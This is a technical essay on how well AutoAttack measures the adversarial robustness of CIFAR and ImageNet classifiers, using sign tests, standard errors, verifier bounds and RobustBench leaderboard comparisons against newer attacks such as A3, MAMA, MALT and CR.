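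The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap. MAMA was stronger than AutoAttack on all 12 of its CIFAR-10 models, and A3 was stronger than AutoAttack on all 47 models in its main comparison. The results are not independent, because the models share test images and often training methods, but chance is still not a plausible explanation for 47 wins out of 47.

*RobustBench* recommends testing new attacks on many models for a related reason. By the time the paper appeared in 2021, researchers had tried so many attacks on one CIFAR-10 network from Madry's group that the best was only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. When the gaps are this small, an attack can move up a place in the ranking by adapting to the peculiarities of that one network.

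### A sign test on the disputed images

The strength of the evidence for a gap depends on the images where the attacks disagree, so the two totals alone are not enough to judge it. A challenger may break some images that AutoAttack misses and miss some that AutoAttack breaks. If the two were equally strong, each would be equally likely to be the one that breaks a disputed image. A sign test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers commonly treat p-values below 0.05 as significant.

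If the challenger gains n images and loses none, the p-value is 2 · (1/2)ⁿ. The table adds two cases with losses.

| Images gained | Images lost | Net gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.15 |

The last three rows have the same net gap, but the evidence weakens as the number of disagreements grows. The 15-to-5 split is CR's actual result on a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues. On the model by Cui and colleagues, CR gained 18 images and lost none, which gives a p-value below 0.00001.

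Melamed and colleagues state that MALT lost no images to AutoAttack on any model. On the ImageNet model Swin-L, MALT gained three images, so a sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 and the result could easily be chance. On the CIFAR-100 model by Gowal and colleagues, it gained seven, which would give 0.016. That p-value is hard to trust, however, because the counting rule for CIFAR-100 excludes failures that the researchers attribute to random variation, and a sign test needs to include them. MALT's gains on the five ImageNet models total ten images, but all five models were tested on the same 5,000 photographs, and an image that is hard to attack on one model may be hard on another. The combined evidence is therefore weaker than ten independent successes would be.

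Most papers publish only totals, so nobody can run the test on their results. Even so, a gap of five images or fewer cannot reach a p-value of 0.05, even if the challenger broke every image that AutoAttack broke. That applies to 7 of A3's 47 gaps, 4 of MAMA's 12 on CIFAR-10, all 5 of MALT's on ImageNet, and 6 of MD-MT's 7 wins in the comparison of 17 models. Lists showing which images each attack broke would settle most of these cases with almost no extra work.

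### The sampling error of the test set

A test set is itself a sample, and a different 10,000 photographs would give a somewhat different robust accuracy. For a proportion p measured on n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

With p = 0.6 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. On the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, it is 0.69 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a CIFAR-10 model with 60% robust accuracy on the test set could plausibly have anywhere from 59% to 61% on new images of the same kind.

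This error is several times as large as a typical gap between AutoAttack and a challenger, but the gap can still be meaningful because both attacks are run on the same images. An unusually easy or hard test set affects both figures in the same way, and only the images that exactly one attack breaks contribute to the uncertainty in the difference. If, on 10,000 images, the challenger breaks 15 that AutoAttack doesn't and fails on 5 that AutoAttack breaks, the gap is 0.10 points and its standard error is about √20/10,000, or 0.045 points.

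The smaller of the two error figures shows that A3 is probably a better attack than AutoAttack. But judging by the larger one, this matters little to someone who wants to know how a model will perform on new images, because replacing AutoAttack with A3 would usually change the estimate less than replacing the test set would.

### A shortened AutoAttack

Researchers who lack the compute for the full ensemble sometimes accept a much larger error. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a new kind of classifier for robust networks and tests it with a reduced AutoAttack that leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, and explains that the shorter attack fails on some borderline images.

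Almost every challenger gains less than half a point over AutoAttack on a conventional model. But the results for the unmodified models vary more than this summary reflects. The table compares them with the full AutoAttack figures for the same models. The Wang networks in the table come from a different group.

| Dataset | Model | Full AutoAttack | Shortened version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
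| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson | 73.71 | 74.1 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang (larger) | 70.69 | 71.3 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cui | 67.73 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang (larger) | 42.67 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cui | 39.18 | 38.6 | −0.6 |

A weaker attack should not produce a clearly lower accuracy than a stronger one on the same images, so the difference in the last row must come from its smaller set of images. Accuracy on 2,500 of the 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.8 points relative to the full set. Even without an attack, the larger Wang network classifies 75.22% of the full CIFAR-100 test set correctly but only 73.6% of this subset. The average difference over the five rows is about 0.1 points.

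Robey and colleagues found that APGD-T with only 30 steps per target came within 0.15 points of the full ensemble on nine CIFAR-10 models, so using fewer steps may weaken the attack by less than half a point. If Wang's version of APGD with the DLR loss is untargeted, as its name suggests, leaving out the targets could weaken it more than cutting the steps does.

The smallest improvement Wang reports for the new classifier is 0.4 points, or ten of 2,500 images, on the larger Wang network for CIFAR-100. Both versions of the network were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more reliable, but the result is still no more reliable than the ten-image gaps between attacks.

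### From agreement to tightness

AutoAttack's estimate is tight if it lies close to the true robust accuracy. The table of 13 networks suggests but does not prove that it is tight, because several differently designed attacks all give estimates within a fraction of a point of AutoAttack's. If AutoAttack had missed many adversarial examples, we might expect one of these attacks to have found them.

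Agreement between attacks can be badly misleading, though. The table below gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of two CIFAR-10 models under a series of attacks, mostly from the tests by Ma and colleagues.

| Attack | AWP | Adv-Interp |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, margin loss | 63.64 | 73.12 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 63.45 | 73.05 |
| ODI | 62.14 | 50.85 |
| APGD, DLR loss | 60.73 | 52.87 |
| MultiTargeted | 60.12 | 66.30 |
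| MD | 60.19 | 45.07 |
| APGD-T | 60.05 | 37.53 |
| AutoAttack | 60.05 | 36.46 |
| A3 | 59.98 | 36.21 |
| LAFEAT, larger version | 59.94 | 35.14 |

On Adv-Interp, PGD with two different losses gave robust accuracies of about 73%, only 0.07 points apart, but the true robust accuracy is at most 35.14%. An evaluator who had run only those attacks could have taken their agreement as a sign that 73% was about right. Both attacks followed the same misleading gradient, so this was not evidence that the model was robust on the images they missed.

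The choice of attack matters much less for AWP than for Adv-Interp, where it still makes a large difference and the newest attacks keep finding more vulnerable images. The last six results for AWP lie within 0.25 points of one another, as we would expect if few vulnerable images remained to be found. A flat series like this is some evidence that the estimate is tight, especially when the attacks differ in loss, starting point and target, but it is not proof, because all the attacks could be missing the same images.

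A method from ecology shows how much depends on whether the attacks are independent. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch and mark some, then see how many of a second catch carry marks. Similarly, if two attacks are independent, one breaks a images that the other misses, the other breaks b that the first misses, and both break m, then about a·b/m vulnerable images escape both. On the model by Wang and colleagues, CR missed 15 images that AutoAttack broke, AutoAttack missed 5 that CR broke, and both broke more than 2,000 others. The formula gives 75/2,000, or about 0.04 images, which taken literally means that the two attacks together found every vulnerable image.

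The assumption behind this result is false. Some images are much harder to attack than others, and an image that withstands one gradient attack is more likely to withstand the next. The formula therefore underestimates the number of vulnerable images that both attacks missed, possibly by a large factor.

The standardized challengers (MD, LAFEAT, MAMA, A3, MALT, CR and PMA) all follow gradients computed through the network. They differ in where they start, which loss they use, which classes they target and how they step. Adding more of them to a comparison improves the coverage of vulnerable images that gradients can reach, but not of those where gradients point the wrong way, as happens with the model of Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack covers such images only with a single run of Square Attack, which is a fairly weak search, as the gain from 30 restarts on that model showed.

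### What a verified lower bound would add

A verifier is a program that tries to produce the certificates needed for a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. Let m be the true class's lead over class i, and let w_y and w_i be the gradients of the two logits. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the smallest possible lead is

m − ε · ‖w_i − w_y‖₁

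where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the gradients. If this number is positive for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the label. Suppose the lead is 2, ε is 0.1 and the absolute differences add up to 15. The smallest lead is then 0.5, and the image is certainly robust.

Deep networks are harder because their gradients change from point to point. A simple verifier carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Each range must cover every value that could occur, and the ranges tend to become much wider than necessary. Suppose a network copies an input x into two units and later subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a verifier that treats the units separately can only bound the result between −2 and 2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove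 that a robust image is robust.

A failed proof therefore doesn't settle whether the model is robust on an image, just as a failed attack doesn't. Certified figures are often far too low, so RobustBench relies on attacks instead of measuring lower bounds. Its maintainers consider attack results much closer to the truth in most cases.

With both kinds of result, an evaluator could bracket AutoAttack's error. If AutoAttack leaves an accuracy of A, the strongest other attack leaves C and a verifier proves V, then

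A − C ≤ AutoAttack's error ≤ A − V

The challengers supply only a lower bound on AutoAttack's error, which is at least 0.10 points on AWP. The papers on MD, MAMA, A3 and MALT report attacks and no certificates, so V, the share of images certified robust, stays at zero and the formula allows an error of up to 60.04 points. Nobody expects an error near that size, but this is based on long experience with attacks on such models, not a proof. If a verifier could certify 59% of the images, the largest possible error would fall to 1.04 points.

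The bracket is only 0.64 points wide for the MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues. But that network was built to be easy to verify, so its result does not carry over to the large CIFAR and ImageNet models on which the single attacks beat AutoAttack. Such a network may also be easier to attack accurately, which would make AutoAttack look tighter on it than on others.

### RobustBench's warnings and outside evaluations

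RobustBench's maintainers treat AutoAttack's figure as provisional. They run the ensemble themselves on each submitted model instead of accepting the developers' results. They may temporarily list a model whose developers do not share the weights, but they mark the evaluation as unverified and may remove the entry.

The software issues two kinds of warning. One appears when a model breaks the leaderboard's rules, for example by giving random answers. The other is a gradient-masking warning based on Square Attack. Its threshold of 0.2 points equals 20 images on CIFAR or 10 on ImageNet. The maintainers introduced this warning because of the model by Xiao and colleagues. When it appears, they mark the leaderboard entry, run further attacks designed for the model, and invite others to do the same. In 2021, the Xiao model's entry was the only one marked.

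On Adv-Interp, LAFEAT used gradients to break 131 more images than AutoAttack. A comparison with Square Attack could easily miss images that a better gradient attack would break, so the absence of a Square Attack warning does not show that the robustness estimate is tight.

Outside evaluations can correct such errors. Anyone can submit a stronger result, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other attack. Some of these results come from the defence's own developers. For instance, Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted and sometimes measured slightly lower accuracy than with AutoAttack alone.

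These figures are also a fairer baseline for challengers. On a large CIFAR-10 network by Rebuffi and colleagues, A3 left 64.19% of images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 64.25%, a gap of six images. Rebuffi and colleagues had already reported 64.20%, so A3 improved on the best known result by one image. On two other networks by the same groups, using the developers' figures instead of AutoAttack's reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.09 percentage points and from 0.09 to 0.07, so most of A3's advantage remains.

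The maintainers have also said they would replace AutoAttack if a new attack were standardized, had no settings to tune and consistently outperformed AutoAttack on a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation. A3 and CR come closest to meeting these conditions on published results, since both outperformed AutoAttack on the great majority of their test models with far less computation. MAMA was tested on fewer models, MALT's advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, and LAFEAT needs extra training for every network.

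Some defences remain outside any such standard. Wang's classifier compares an image's features with a typical example of each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Its answer for one image can therefore change with the rest of the batch, which conflicts with the purpose of RobustBench's rule that a model must answer consistently. The classifier also switches abruptly between classes and gives unreliable gradients, so Wang attacks smoother stand-ins for the model, transfers the altered images to the real one, and adds Square Attack. Under this test, the new classifier raises the Bartoldson network's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. The leaderboard uses a different test, so this result cannot simply be ranked first there.

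### Effects on rankings and the top entries

A stronger attack changes a ranking only if it lowers some models' robust accuracy more than others'. On most CIFAR-10 models, A3 breaks 5 to 15 more images than AutoAttack, so two of these models could change places only if AutoAttack had put them within ten images of each other.

Replacing AutoAttack with one of these attacks rarely changes the ranking of models in the published comparisons. MAMA ranks its 12 CIFAR-10 defences in the same order as AutoAttack, even though its gap on the label-smoothing model is 0.40 points. MALT also keeps the order of its four CIFAR-100 models and its five ImageNet models. Near the top of A3's list, AutoAttack puts a network called RLPE two images ahead of the Geometry model, but A3 puts it two images behind. That comparison is unsound under either attack, because Liu and colleagues attacked RLPE at 8/255 and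 Geometry at 0.031.

The two-classifier CIFAR-10 model by Bai and colleagues did lose places in the ranking. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.06%, ahead of the model by Cui and colleagues at 67.73%. CR lowers these figures to 67.35% and 67.55%, which reverses the order. The 17 attacks that Xie and colleagues ran in sequence lower the Bai model to 67.07%, and it also falls behind the smaller Wang network at 67.20%. Its two-classifier design is unusual, so it is a less typical test of AutoAttack than the single networks ranked near it.

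The models at the top of the CIFAR-10 list are too far apart for such changes. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of the five strongest models with both AutoAttack and CR results.

| Model | AutoAttack | CR | Gap | Lead over the next model under CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson (first) | 73.71 | 73.59 | +0.12 | 1.74 |
| Amini | 72.08 | 71.85 | +0.23 | 0.43 |
| Bartoldson (second) | 71.59 | 71.42 | +0.17 | 0.43 |
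| Peng | 71.07 | 70.99 | +0.08 | 0.43 |
| Wang (larger) | 70.69 | 70.56 | +0.13 | – |

Even the smallest lead of one model over the next in the ranking is almost twice the largest gap. To reorder these models, an attack would have to exploit a weakness that one model has and its neighbour lacks.

The leaderboard has continued to change. Wang lists a Bartoldson network first on CIFAR-10, while the top entry in Bunzel's count from the same year has 75.28% robust accuracy, so the two probably used different versions of the list. On CIFAR-100, Wang lists the larger Wang network first. It correctly classifies 42.67% of images under AutoAttack, 42.66% under MALT and 42.57% under CR. On ImageNet, the first entry is a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues. Melamed and colleagues tested a different Swin-L, by Liu and colleagues, so MALT's three-image gain there does not correct the current leader's figure.
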